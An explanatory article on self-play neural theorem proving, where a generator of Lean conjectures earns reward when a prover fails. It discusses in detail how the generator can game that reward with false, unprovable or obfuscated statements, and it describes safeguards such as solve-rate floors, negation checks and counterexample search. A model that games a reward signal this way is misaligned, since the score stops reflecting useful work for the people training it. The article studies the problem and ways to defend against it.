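# Unprovable and obfuscated conjectures when generators are rewarded for prover failure

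## How a conjecture generator is trained against a prover

In neural theorem proving, language models write mathematical proofs that a computer program can check. Since about 2024, several research groups have trained two models side by side, a generator that writes mathematical statements and a prover that tries to prove them. The generator's statements give the prover a steady supply of practice material. The training algorithm tries to raise the generator's reward, a number that depends on how the prover performs.

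Many designs encourage harder problems by rewarding the generator more when the prover succeeds less often. But the generator can also increase this reward with statements that are false, impossible to prove or disprove, or merely badly written. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the drift towards badly written statements as reward hacking, because the generator's score rises while its statements stop helping the prover.

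### Formal statements and proof checkers

A formal statement is a mathematical claim in a language with an exact grammar, so that a computer can process the claim without interpreting English. Lean is one such language, and its users write both claims and proofs in it. Isabelle is another. Here is a short theorem in Lean, with a proof:

```lean
theorem square_bound (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1) :
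    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by
  nlinarith [h0]
```

In English, the statement is: "Let x be a real number. Suppose that x is at least 0 and that x is at most 1. Then 1 + x² is at most (1 + x)²." Everything up to the sign `:=` is the statement, and `h0` and `h1` name the two assumptions. The last line is the proof. It calls a tactic, a small program that searches for an argument, and gives it the assumption that x is not negative. The proof on paper is equally short. The right-hand side expands to 1 + 2x + x², which exceeds the left-hand side by 2x, and 2x is not negative. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) quotes this statement, with different names and layout, from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 Lean statements machine-translated from ordinary mathematical prose.

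A proof checker is a program that mechanically accepts or rejects a proof. Lean's proof checker is the kernel, a small core program that only checks proofs in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel checks whatever proof a tactic finds, so a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through. According to *Theorems* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean also processes the whole statement before the proof, so that a change in the proof does not accidentally alter the claim.

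The guarantee depends on which axioms a proof uses. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a proof and treats the gap as an extra axiom, so a careful user has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem and expects at most three standard ones. Even a valid proof doesn't ensure that the statement means what its writer intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first.

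### Why systems write their own statements

The older way to train a prover starts from a fixed set of statements. The prover samples many attempts at each one, the checker picks out the correct proofs, and training makes the prover more likely to produce them. This works until the remaining statements are too hard for the prover.

A prover learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The objective that Bailey and colleagues use multiplies the log-probability of each attempt by its mark, which is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, and sums the results. Eight rejected attempts at a statement therefore add zero to the sum and do not change the model. Other objectives compare each attempt's mark with the average of its group, but when all eight marks are equal, every difference is zero and the model still does not change.

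Such problems can take up most of the computing budget. Dong and Ma report that in one earlier system, 98.5% of the computation spent on sampling proofs produced no proof. At one point in their experiments with Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the still unproved statements succeeded, or about one in 19,000.

More human-written statements would help, but few exist, especially at an advanced level. Machine translation into formal language increases the supply. According to Nature Asia (2025), Google DeepMind trained its prover, AlphaProof, using 80 million statements translated this way. Dong and Ma argue that a larger set does not remove the limit, because a prover is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from any number of high-school problems.

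Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, had described the same obstacle with a thought experiment. A prover is trained on 100 theorems with known proofs and on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover improves until it can prove the 100 theorems, then stops improving because no small change to it makes a visible difference on Goldbach. It lacks intermediate statements that it can prove and that are useful for proving the conjecture. Nagashima therefore proposed treating conjecturing and proving as one problem.

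The generator is meant to supply those statements. In Dong and Ma's Isabelle experiments, the prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures but almost none of the unproved statements in the fixed set. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the conjectures, since their generator trained only on conjectures that the prover had proved. Still, it shows that the training signal came mainly from the conjectures rather than from the unproved statements.

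### One round of self-play

In self-play, the prover trains on the generator's statements, and the generator receives a reward based on the prover's results. Training runs in rounds, often several dozen and in one case about 200.

Each round starts with a prompt to the generator, and the contents of the prompt vary by design. STP, the system of Dong and Ma, supplies a theorem that the prover has already proved, together with the proof. SGS, the system of Bailey and colleagues, supplies a target problem that the prover has not yet solved and asks for a simpler statement that would help with it. Given the inequality about 1 + x², the STP generator produced the conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1 and every x between 0 and 1. A conjecture here is a formal statement that has no known proof when the generator writes it. Lean can immediately check whether the text is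 well formed, and the training program can discard text that is not, but this check does not establish whether the conjecture is true.

Next the prover makes k separate attempts at a complete proof, which differ because the model samples its output at random. SGS uses k = 8 and STP uses k = 32. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which explicitly trains the generator and prover as adversaries, uses k = 16.

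The checker then marks attempt number j with vⱼ = 1 if it accepts the proof and vⱼ = 0 if it does not. The solve rate is the average mark, which *CompassPlay* (2026), a recent study of generator rewards, writes as

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k.

With k = 8, the solve rate can take nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8. It estimates the chance that this prover, in its current state, proves the statement in one attempt.

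Finally, the prover trains on the accepted proofs, but STP, SGS and GAR all leave out statements that it solves in more than half of its attempts, on the view that it has little left to learn from them. The generator trains on its own conjectures, which makes it more likely to produce conjectures like those that earned a high reward. The next round starts with the updated models. A conjecture that the prover solved once in eight attempts may be solved five times in eight a few rounds later, so the generator then has to produce something harder to earn the same reward.

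### The failure reward

A failure reward is any reward for the generator that rises as the solve rate falls. The simplest is 1 − s. Suppose that the generator has written three conjectures and the prover has made eight attempts at each. (The counts are invented for the example.)

| Conjecture | Accepted proofs | s | 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for n ≥ 1 and x from 0 to 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
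| A harder inequality that needs an unusual substitution | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x from −1 to 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 |

The reward works as intended in the first two rows, where the harder statement receives three and a half times as much reward as the easier one. The third row is the original theorem with its range of x extended below zero, which makes it false. At x = −1/2 the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 0.25. As long as the checker is sound, no amount of training will enable a prover to prove this statement, so it always receives the maximum reward. It also took less work to write than either of the others.

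The update can widen the gaps between rewards further, because SGS rescales the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a system applied that step to the bare failure reward in the table, the three conjectures would enter the update with weights of 0, 0.83 and 1. The generator would learn nothing from the first conjecture and most from the false one, which would give the prover no training signal.

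Published systems seldom use 1 − s alone. *CompassPlay* describes the common version as 1 − s for statements with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues likewise set the reward to zero when every attempt fails, on the ground that the statement is then "too difficult or unsolvable". Under this rule, a solve-rate floor, a statement receives no reward unless at least one attempt proves it. The floor removes the third row's reward, but it also removes the reward for a deep theorem that the prover happened to miss eight times. Any statement proved in one of eight attempts can still receive the second row's 0.875, whatever makes it difficult.

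Wang and colleagues also had to correct the reward because their provers often changed the statement while proving it. The full reward is (1 − s)(1 − m), where m is the share of attempts that changed the statement. In a run without a penalty for these changes, that share rose from 43% to 74% over the first few training steps.

Reversing the sign of the reward does not help, because a generator rewarded more when the prover succeeds can write trivial statements such as 1 + 1 = 2.

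### What an unproved statement can be

The checker guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, but it does not show whether an unproved statement is worth having. Rewarding the generator for prover failure exposes this gap. If all eight attempts at a statement are rejected, the training program records eight zeros, and four quite different kinds of statement can produce that result.

- The statement may be false, in the sense that the axioms refute it. The third row of the table is an example.
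- It may be independent, which means that the axioms in use can neither prove nor refute it. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, stands in this relation to the usual axioms of set theory.
- It may be provable but beyond this prover. In the experiments of Bailey and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of 3,323 target problems unsolved after 4 million generated outputs. A self-play run of twice that length proved nearly a tenth of them, so at least those had proofs all along.
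- It may be provable and obfuscated, which means that its difficulty comes from how it is written and not from its mathematical content. Replace every x in the inequality about 1 + x² with a page-long expression that simplifies to x, and the prover may well fail on a fact that it could otherwise prove in one line.

False and independent statements differ logically from each other and from provable ones. The negation of a false statement has a proof, while an independent statement can be neither proved nor disproved. Hard and obfuscated statements are both provable, and the distinction between them is less sharp because no axiom defines mathematical content. A statement can also be both to some degree.

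The checker cannot help draw that line, because it does not assess statements beyond checking that they are well formed. For example, the proof of the small theorem about 1 + x² does not use the assumption that x is at most 1. A human editor would delete the assumption, but Lean accepts the theorem with or without it. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the difficulty to a difference between mathematics and board games. The rules of Go determine the starting position and who has won, whereas the rules of a formal system determine whether a proof is correct but not which statements to try to prove.

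Poesia and colleagues' system Minimo started with only the axioms of a domain, such as arithmetic or group theory, and had to generate its own conjectures. Its generator was trained to produce statements that were provable but hard for the current prover. Even with this restriction to provable statements, its conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated rather than deeper, as Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*.

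## What a failed proof attempt shows about a statement

A rejected proof shows that one argument was wrong, not that the statement is false, because provers write many bad proofs of true theorems. Many rejected proofs of the same statement are stronger evidence that it is false, since the prover would probably have succeeded by then if the statement were true and easy. The strength of this evidence depends on the share of conjectures that are false and the share of true ones that the prover can prove, and nobody running the training can observe either share directly.

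### Better provers leave more junk among their failures

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 conjectures, 500 true and 500 false. A prover proves 400 of the true ones and, since the checker is sound, none of the false ones. Of the 600 conjectures left unproved, 500 (83%) are false. A better prover proves 480 of the true ones, leaving 520 unproved, of which 500 (96%) are false.

In general, let f be the share of all conjectures that are false and q the share of the true ones that the prover proves. The share of false conjectures among the unproved ones is

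f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − q)).

As q approaches 1, this share also approaches 1, however few false conjectures there were at the start, provided that there were some.

| False at the start | False among failures when q = 80% | False among failures when q = 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 74% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.6% |

This is awkward for self-play, whose purpose is to improve the prover. In the half-and-half example, one in six of the first prover's failures is a true theorem that deserves a high reward. For the better prover it is one in 26. (Independent statements would join the false ones among the failures.)

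### Twenty unproved statements examined by hand

LeanWorkbook, a real collection of statements, resembles the invented one. After 48 rounds of self-play in Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook's statements. Dong and Ma then examined 20 randomly chosen unproved statements by hand and judged 7 provable and 13 unprovable.

Most of the 13 statements contain ordinary mistakes. One is an inequality about three real numbers that lacks the assumption that they are positive, and it fails at (−0.5, 1, 1). Another is the claim that a matrix must be zero if its product with its own transpose is zero, which is true for real matrices but not for the complex matrices in the statement. Nine of the 13 were accurate translations of faulty English, so machine translation was not the main cause of the errors.

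From a sample of only twenty, Dong and Ma estimate with 95% confidence that the best possible pass rate on LeanWorkbook is between 38.7% and 68.5%. This would mean that between 44% and 86% of the unproved statements are unprovable.

The count of 13 is also slightly too low, because one of the seven supposedly provable statements is false. The statement is that if a and b are different natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 ≤ gcd(a, b)⁴. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy the assumptions, but the conclusion becomes 4 ≤ 1. At least 14 of the 20 statements are therefore unprovable, and a careful human reader can also miss a false statement.

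Even on the original count, about 46% of LeanWorkbook would be unprovable, close to the half in the example. STP would then have proved a little over half of the provable statements. If a later prover proved 96% of the provable statements, about 96% of the statements it failed to prove would be unprovable. However, LeanWorkbook's statements came from human mathematical writing, so these figures do not show what share of a trained generator's statements would be false.

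### How a true theorem can fail every time

What a failure shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a prover has chance p of proving a statement in one attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For an easy theorem with p = 1/2, eight failures in a row have a probability of 0.4%. For a hard one with p = 1/100, the probability is 92%, and even 128 attempts all fail 28% of the time. Eight failures therefore nearly rule out an easy theorem, but they barely help distinguish a false statement from the very hard theorems the generator was supposed to find.

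*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from topology. A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open, and a proof of this theorem has been in print since 1965. OpenAI's o3 model failed to prove it in Lean in all 80 attempts, each of which allowed up to 16 submissions with Lean's error messages as feedback. When the researchers asked o3 16 times for a proof in English, it answered every time that the theorem was false.

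Kasaura and colleagues then added to the prompt other theorems and proofs that o3 had generated earlier, and 7 of 80 attempts succeeded. If the success rate had been the same without this material, the chance of 80 straight failures would have been about 1 in 1,500, so the prompt clearly made a difference. The proof they print uses none of the earlier theorems as a lemma, which suggests that o3 picked up methods from them. They say they chose o3 over the later GPT-5 because GPT-5 was too good from the start. A statement can therefore look false when one model fails to prove it, even though that model's successor could.

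In a larger test in the same work, o3 tried to prove 2,123 theorems that already had checked proofs, this time without the helpful context. It proved 1,935, and all 188 failures were on true statements. The 83% in the earlier example comes from its mixture of conjectures, and what a failed attempt shows about a statement depends on that mixture.

### Why training is worse than filtering

A researcher who merely collected the 600 unproved conjectures as "hard problems" would have a poor collection, but the number of false conjectures would stay at 500. Self-play goes further, because the generator learns from the reward and writes the next batch accordingly. The argument that false conjectures will then take over rests on five premises:

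- A conjecture with no accepted proof receives the highest reward.
- Training makes the generator more likely to write conjectures like those that earned a high reward, whatever the reason for the reward.
- The generator can produce false conjectures more reliably than deep true ones.
- A true conjecture loses its reward once the prover learns to prove it, while a false one keeps its reward forever.
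- Nothing else in the training discourages false conjectures.

The claim about reliability is the least certain, but it is plausible. A deep theorem has to be both true and difficult, whereas the generator can write a false statement by deleting an assumption from a known theorem, much as the LeanWorkbook inequality lost the condition that its variables are positive. If the generator produces such statements even occasionally, rewarding it for prover failure will make them more common, even if it has no plan to deceive the prover.

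A better prover strengthens the incentive to write false conjectures. Suppose the reward is 1 for an unproved conjecture and 0 for a proved one. False conjectures always earn 1, while true conjectures earn an average of 0.2 against the first prover in the example and 0.04 against the better one. The average reward for a false conjecture therefore rises from 5 times that for a true one to 25 times.

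The argument can still fail, because a language model pretrained on a great deal of correct mathematics may start with a strong tendency to write true statements. Many training methods also preserve such tendencies by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Under this penalty, the optimal generator's probability for each conjecture is the original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the conjecture's reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

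The strength of this protection depends on β. Suppose 1% of a generator's conjectures are false at the start and, in the worst case, the true ones earn nothing. With β = 1, the false share can rise to at most 2.7%, but with β = 0.1 it rises above 99%. But a heavy penalty also limits the generator's shift toward hard true conjectures by the same factor.

A short run may also end before the drift becomes serious, particularly if false conjectures are rare at first. Early results therefore warrant caution, because a generator that behaves well for 20 rounds may not for 200.

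Prompting the generator with real problems will probably keep its conjectures on the same subject, but it doesn't ensure that they are true. The false inequality in the earlier table of rewards, for example, was a real theorem with a wider range for x. STP's solve-rate floor is a stronger safeguard. STP trains its generator only on conjectures with a solve rate above 0 and no higher than 1/4, so the first premise doesn't apply to it.

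### Two systems that reward the generator for solver failure

Outside formal mathematics, two groups have built systems that reward a generator when the solver fails, and both added a safeguard to keep the tasks meaningful. Their generators write tasks in English, so the equivalent of a false conjecture is a meaningless request, an impossible one, or a question with the wrong answer attached.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both generator and solver. The generator wrote a request q, and the solver wrote several answers to it. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored each answer. In the basic version, the generator's reward is −V(q), where V(q) is the average score. This version sets no minimum for V(q), so the request whose answers have the lowest average score gets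 the highest reward.

The researchers used a Kullback–Leibler penalty to stop the generator from writing meaningless, hostile text, but in some experiments the game still eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". They therefore had the original model grade each exchange from 0 to 7 and added the average grade, V_Q(q), to the generator's reward, making it −V(q) + V_Q(q). They also added the grade to the solver's reward. They say this was meant to guide the game towards high-quality interaction, and they report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

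Two of the grade's seven points concern whether the request is clear and has an identifiable task, and the other five concern the answer. The generator therefore loses part of its reward when the solver answers badly, which partly cancels the reward it gets for the solver's failure.

The grade's measured benefit varied with the starting model. Self-play from the base model reached a win rate of 40.1% against that model without the grade and 40.6% with it. A model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, started at 40.9%, and self-play lowered its win rate to 40.0% without the grade and raised it to 43.1% with it. The one pattern of nonsense that Kuba and colleagues describe in detail also came from the solver, which answered most requests in Python because one reward model scored that highly. This is evidence that self-play can go wrong, but only indirect evidence that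 the generator causes this.

The sample requests come closer to the predicted drift. After 500 iterations, the generator asked about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters on one 12-liter scuba tank, and after 1,500, for a new programming language built in under 1,000 characters. The solver described both later tasks as extremely or highly challenging, "if not impossible". These are only three chosen examples, so they can't show how common such requests were.

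Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, had their generator write mathematics questions together with answers. The solver's pass rate p is the share of its attempts that match the generator's answer. A wrong answer from the generator can therefore make an easy question look hard. The reward is

(1.1 − p) + 0.2d, if p is above 0.2 and d is at least 0.3, and otherwise 0,

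where d is the share of recent questions that the new question does not closely resemble. The constant is 1.1 so that a question that the solver always gets right still earns slightly more than an unsolvable or badly formatted one. The researchers set the reward to zero at low pass rates to prevent reward hacking, and they name questions with incorrect answers as the example.

They also measured how often this problem occurred. They sampled 100 questions from each saved version of a 1.7-billion-parameter generator over 200 training steps and compared its answers with those of GPT-5 Mini.

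| Solver's pass rate | Generator's answers that matched GPT-5 Mini's |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 30.7% |
| Above 0.2 but below 1 | 73.0% |
| Exactly 1 | 90.2% |

About 69% of the questions that the solver failed most often thus had answers that did not match GPT-5 Mini's. GPT-5 Mini also makes mistakes, probably more on hard questions, so the true share of wrong answers may be lower, but the gap between the rows is large. Without the cutoff, a reward of 1.1 − p would have favored this group, which had the lowest share of matching answers. The cutoff also discards the questions in this group whose answers were right. With the cutoff, the share of matching answers across all questions rose from 50% to 58.7% during training, so the generator did not drift towards wrong answers.

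### "Non-trivial" statements in LeanConjecturer

Failure can distort a collection of statements even when no generator is learning from it. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, asked o3 to write variations on theorems from 40 files of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. They did not train o3. It produced 12,289 conjectures, which they filtered in three steps:

| Test | Conjectures remaining |
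|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 10,950 |
| The command `exact?` finds no existing result that proves it at once | 4,130 |
| The general-purpose tactic `aesop` fails to prove it | 3,776 |

Onda and colleagues call the second group novel and the third non-trivial. Both labels mean that an automated tool failed to find a proof. They acknowledge that the truth of these conjectures is undetermined and that some may be false. But they also take the 3,776 conjectures as a sign that their system can challenge the best provers. This does not follow, because `aesop` is far weaker than those provers and fails on every false statement.

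The filters raise the proportion of false statements. A false conjecture always passes the `aesop` test, and it passes the `exact?` test unless it repeats an earlier conjecture, because the researchers included those in the search. If 10% of the 10,950 well-formed conjectures were false and none of these was a repeat, all 1,095 would remain after filtering and make up 29% of the "non-trivial" group.

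Onda and colleagues do not report how many of the 3,776 a prover later proved. Their proof results cover small sets of conjectures in topology, the main one containing 192 conjectures, some true and some false, about the interiors and closures of sets. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter prover, made 128 attempts at each and proved 47. After 34 passes of further training, successful attempts rose from 2,285 to 5,307 out of 24,576, but the number of conjectures proved rose only to 50. On a separate set of 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets, the prover proved 9 both before and after the training.

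The prover became much more reliable on conjectures that it could already prove and made almost no progress on the rest. This pattern could arise if a large share of the conjectures were false, or if they were true but too hard for a small model to prove. More failed attempts at the remaining 142 would do little to show which explanation is right, whereas proving a conjecture's negation would show that the conjecture is false.

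## False statements and the attempt to disprove them

In a negation check, the training program writes the opposite of a statement in the formal language, and a prover makes several attempts to prove that opposite. One accepted proof shows that the original statement is false, so the program can drop it. If every attempt fails, the statement remains undecided, because failing to disprove a statement does not show that it is true.

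### How to form the negation

Take the claim that every whole number n ≥ 1 satisfies n² > n. It fails at n = 1, where both sides equal 1. Its negation is that some n ≥ 1 satisfies n² ≤ n, and the same number proves it. In Lean, the negation and its proof look like this:

```lean
theorem refuted : ¬ (∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → n^2 > n) := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h1
```

The sign `¬` means "not" and negates the whole claim, including "every n". The proof assumes the claim, applies it to n = 1 and gets 1² > 1, which is false.

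The negation sign `¬` is easy to misplace because Lean users normally write a theorem's variables and assumptions before a colon and its conclusion after it, as in `(n : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ n) : n^2 > n`, which is false at n = 1. A program that inserts `¬` just after the colon negates only the conclusion, producing the claim that n² ≤ n for every n ≥ 1, which is also false because 2² > 2. The prover can then prove neither version, and the program records a false statement as undecided.

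Most generated statements have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where H stands for the assumptions and C for the conclusion. The correct negation is "for some x, H(x) holds and C(x) does not". Negating only the conclusion gives "for every x, if H(x) then not C(x)". The two versions behave differently in two of the four possible cases:

| Case | Statement | Correct negation | Conclusion-only negation |
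|---|---|---|---|
| C holds for every x that satisfies H | True | False | False |
| C fails for some x that satisfy H and holds for others | False | True | False |
| C fails for every x that satisfies H | False | True | True |
| No x satisfies H | True | False | True |

(The first three rows assume that some x satisfies H.)

The second row probably covers most real mistakes. One example is the LeanWorkbook inequality that lacked the assumption of positive numbers, which holds for positive numbers but fails for some others. A check of the conclusion alone misses every such statement.

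*FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully language models translate mathematics into Lean, negates statements correctly. Its program separates a theorem's parameters from its body and builds ¬(∀x, P(x)). DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then makes two attempts to prove the statement and two to prove its negation, and the outcome is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". Because the negation is correct, a statement can't be both proved and refuted unless Lean's axioms contradict each other.

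### Contradictory assumptions

In the table's last row, no x satisfies the assumptions. Such a statement is true but useless, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model that translated competition problems into Lean. The statement assumes, among other things, that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and it concludes that an angle θ equals 5π/3. The assumption fails for z = 1, so Lean would accept a proof that θ equals 5π/3 and also a proof that it does not.

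A correct negation check can't detect this defect, because the statement is true. A conclusion-only check might "refute" the statement, but for the wrong reason. Xin and colleagues used a separate test called hypothesis rejection, in which they kept the assumptions, replaced the conclusion with `False` and ran the prover. If it found a proof, the assumptions contradicted each other, and they discarded the statement. For the claim about θ, the proof was one line long and applied the bad assumption to z = 1. However, the test finds only the contradictions that the prover can derive.

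The second example from Xin and colleagues shows how hard it is to repair a faulty statement. The translated statement assumed that a certain determinant equals one fixed number D for all nonzero real numbers a, b and c, and concluded that D² = 154. The determinant works out to −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 when all three numbers are 1 and 2 when c changes to 2, so no single D satisfies the assumption. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected version in which D is the determinant for the given a, b and c, and the conclusion is still D² = 154. That version is also false, because D² is 169 when a, b and c are all 1. This one triple is enough to prove the negation of the whole statement. A check that negates only the conclusion would fail, because it would have to prove that D² is never 154, and other triples do give 154.

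Repairing a statement can still be worthwhile. The prover in *h1* (2026) proved eight statements from Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems written in Lean. Two of the eight were corrected before they were proved.

### Searching for a proof and a disproof together

DeepSeek-Prover, built in 2024, searched for proofs and disproofs at the same time, mainly to save computing time. Xin and colleagues started with 869,659 ordinary-language problems and kept 712,073 Lean statements after filtering by quality and by hypothesis rejection. They observed that at least 20% of the model's statements were still incorrect after filtering. A prover that searches only for proofs uses its whole search budget on each incorrect statement.

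They therefore searched in parallel for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation. Each search had a limit of k attempts, and both stopped as soon as either succeeded.

An invented example shows how the double search can reduce the number of attempts. Suppose that 80 of 100 statements are true and 20 are false, that k = 64, and that the prover always succeeds on its fourth attempt at whichever side is provable. A search for proofs alone takes 4 attempts on each true statement and 64 on each false one, or 1,600 in total. The double search takes 8 attempts on every statement, or 800 in total. But if neither search succeeds, the double search takes 128 attempts instead of 64, so it loses its advantage when many statements are too hard to decide.

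Xin and colleagues write the two searches as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where Γ is the assumptions and P is the conclusion. Read literally, this negates only the conclusion, so the second search would miss any statement that fails for some values and holds for others. They also say that a proof of either one conclusively shows that the other is unprovable. With this notation, that is correct only if the assumptions are consistent, which is another reason to run hypothesis rejection first.

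The system trained on the disproofs as well as the proofs. This is sound because disproving a statement proves its negation. Bad translations therefore still produced usable training data. The published experiments measure the effects of the amount of data, the quality filter and repeated rounds of training, but none isolates the effect of the disproofs.

AlphaProof used disproof on a larger scale. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), one model translated about a million informal problems into Lean, and a second searched for proofs or disproofs of them. Each verified result went back into training. In the competition, some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one. The announcement gives no count of disproofs, so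 it does not show how many false statements the search missed.

In both systems, false statements arose by accident. Xin and colleagues' model translated existing problems and received no reward when the prover failed. AlphaProof also trained on variations of the contest problems during the competition, but a fixed model wrote these, as Bailey and colleagues point out. A false variation could waste computing time, but it could not train the generator to produce more of them. The success of these systems is therefore good evidence that disproof helps remove false statements from a collection, but weak evidence that it can restrain a generator rewarded for the prover's failures.

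### Programs that look for counterexamples

Proof assistants already include programs that look for counterexamples without a language model. These use much less compute than a prover with billions of parameters, so a training program can run them first.

| Program | How it searches | What it can refute | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickcheck (Isabelle) | Evaluates the statement on small or random values | Claims about numbers, lists and other data that a program can compute with | Claims that no program can evaluate, and rare or large counterexamples |
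| Nitpick (Isabelle) | Uses a logic solver to look for a small finite structure in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails | Claims about sets, relations and abstract operations, including many that Quickcheck cannot evaluate | Claims that fail only in large or infinite structures |
| Plausible (Lean) | Evaluates the statement on random values of growing size | Claims about data that Lean can compute with | Rare or large counterexamples, and most claims about real numbers |

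Testing small values catches many errors. One statement that Dong and Ma judged provable by hand fails at a = 0 and b = 1, and a program that tries small natural numbers would find them almost at once. The false inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x from −1 to 1 fails at x = −1, also among the first values to try. Quickcheck can test this inequality because Isabelle lets it use fractions in place of real numbers. Plausible can't test it until a user restates it for fractions, because Lean has no general procedure for deciding whether one real number is at most another.

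A search through finite sets, such as Nitpick's, cannot disprove the claim that every function from a set to itself that never repeats a value reaches every element of the set. The claim is true of all finite sets but false of the natural numbers, where the function n + 1 never repeats a value and never reaches 0.

Provers can fill some of these gaps. For example, the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, i) and (0, 0) refutes the LeanWorkbook claim about complex matrices, because its product with its transpose is zero. The only entry that could be nonzero is 1 + i², which is 0. Random testing in Lean has the same difficulty with complex numbers as with real ones, but a language model may recall or work out this matrix and then prove that it is a counterexample.

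A reported counterexample should also lead to a proof that Lean accepts, because testing programs can contain bugs and Nitpick can report examples that depend on its finite approximation of an infinite set. The proof is usually easy, since the prover only has to substitute the values and calculate.

### A problem set that had passed the check

The target problems for SGS show how many doubtful statements can survive a negation check. Bailey and colleagues began with Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of machine-translated problems, and removed those that the STP prover solved in more than half of its eight attempts. A stronger model, Kimina-Prover-Preview, then made eight attempts at every remaining problem and eight at its negation. The researchers dropped a problem if Kimina proved the negation even once or the problem itself more than twice.

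The language model GPT-5 Mini labelled 5,000 problems, drawn at random from the survivors, as solvable, unsolvable or unknown. It labelled 1,677 of them, or 34%, unsolvable. Removing these left the 3,323 target problems.

The labels are a model's judgments, not disproofs. GPT-5 Mini may call a true theorem unsolvable because the theorem looks odd or because it can't find a proof, as o3 did 16 times with the theorem about alpha-open sets. It may also have missed false statements, especially among those it labeled "unknown", which were kept. Bailey and colleagues report no proof or manual check of the labels. Their purpose doesn't require one, since losing some good problems from a large collection does little harm, but without one the 34% remains an estimate.

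If the labels are right, the check missed many false statements. The share it caught depends on how many there were before the check, which Bailey and colleagues don't report. It caught about half of them if half of the problems that were not too easy were false, and about 87% if four-fifths were.

A low catch rate could result from too few attempts or from the form of the negation. Eight attempts are few for a difficult disproof. Each attempt must succeed with a probability of about 1/4 for the check to catch 90% of such statements, and at 1/20 the check misses 66%. Bailey and colleagues do not specify how they negate a statement. If they negated only the conclusion, the check would miss most statements that are false because they lack an assumption, however many attempts Kimina made.

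The labelling prompt instructs GPT-5 Mini to count a problem with contradictory assumptions as solvable, because the problem is vacuously true. This fits the aim of removing statements without a proof. Xin and colleagues would have discarded the same problem, since they wanted statements with mathematical content. Neither a negation check nor a solvability label filters out statements that lack such content.

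### False statements that survive

One counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim, but the smallest one can be enormous. For small values of n, the numbers n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 have no common factor greater than 1. The first exception is a value of n with 52 digits. No program that tries values in order, or picks them at random from a modest range, will reach it.

A good prover might find a counterexample by using the resultant of the two expressions, a fixed whole number that every common factor must divide. A mathematician or a program can work back from the resultant's prime factors to a value of n for which the expressions share a factor. Finding n is the only hard part. Once it is known, the disproof is short, because a computer can find a common factor of two 900-digit numbers almost instantly.

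Pólya's conjecture is harder to refute, even with the counterexample known. George Pólya suggested in 1919 that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. Colin Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and the smallest counterexample is n = 906,150,257. A direct check must count the prime factors of more than 900 million numbers. An ordinary compiled program can do this, but Lean's kernel accepts its answer only with an extra axiom. Doing the calculation inside the kernel would take far longer than the 200 seconds Bailey and colleagues allowed for each proof.

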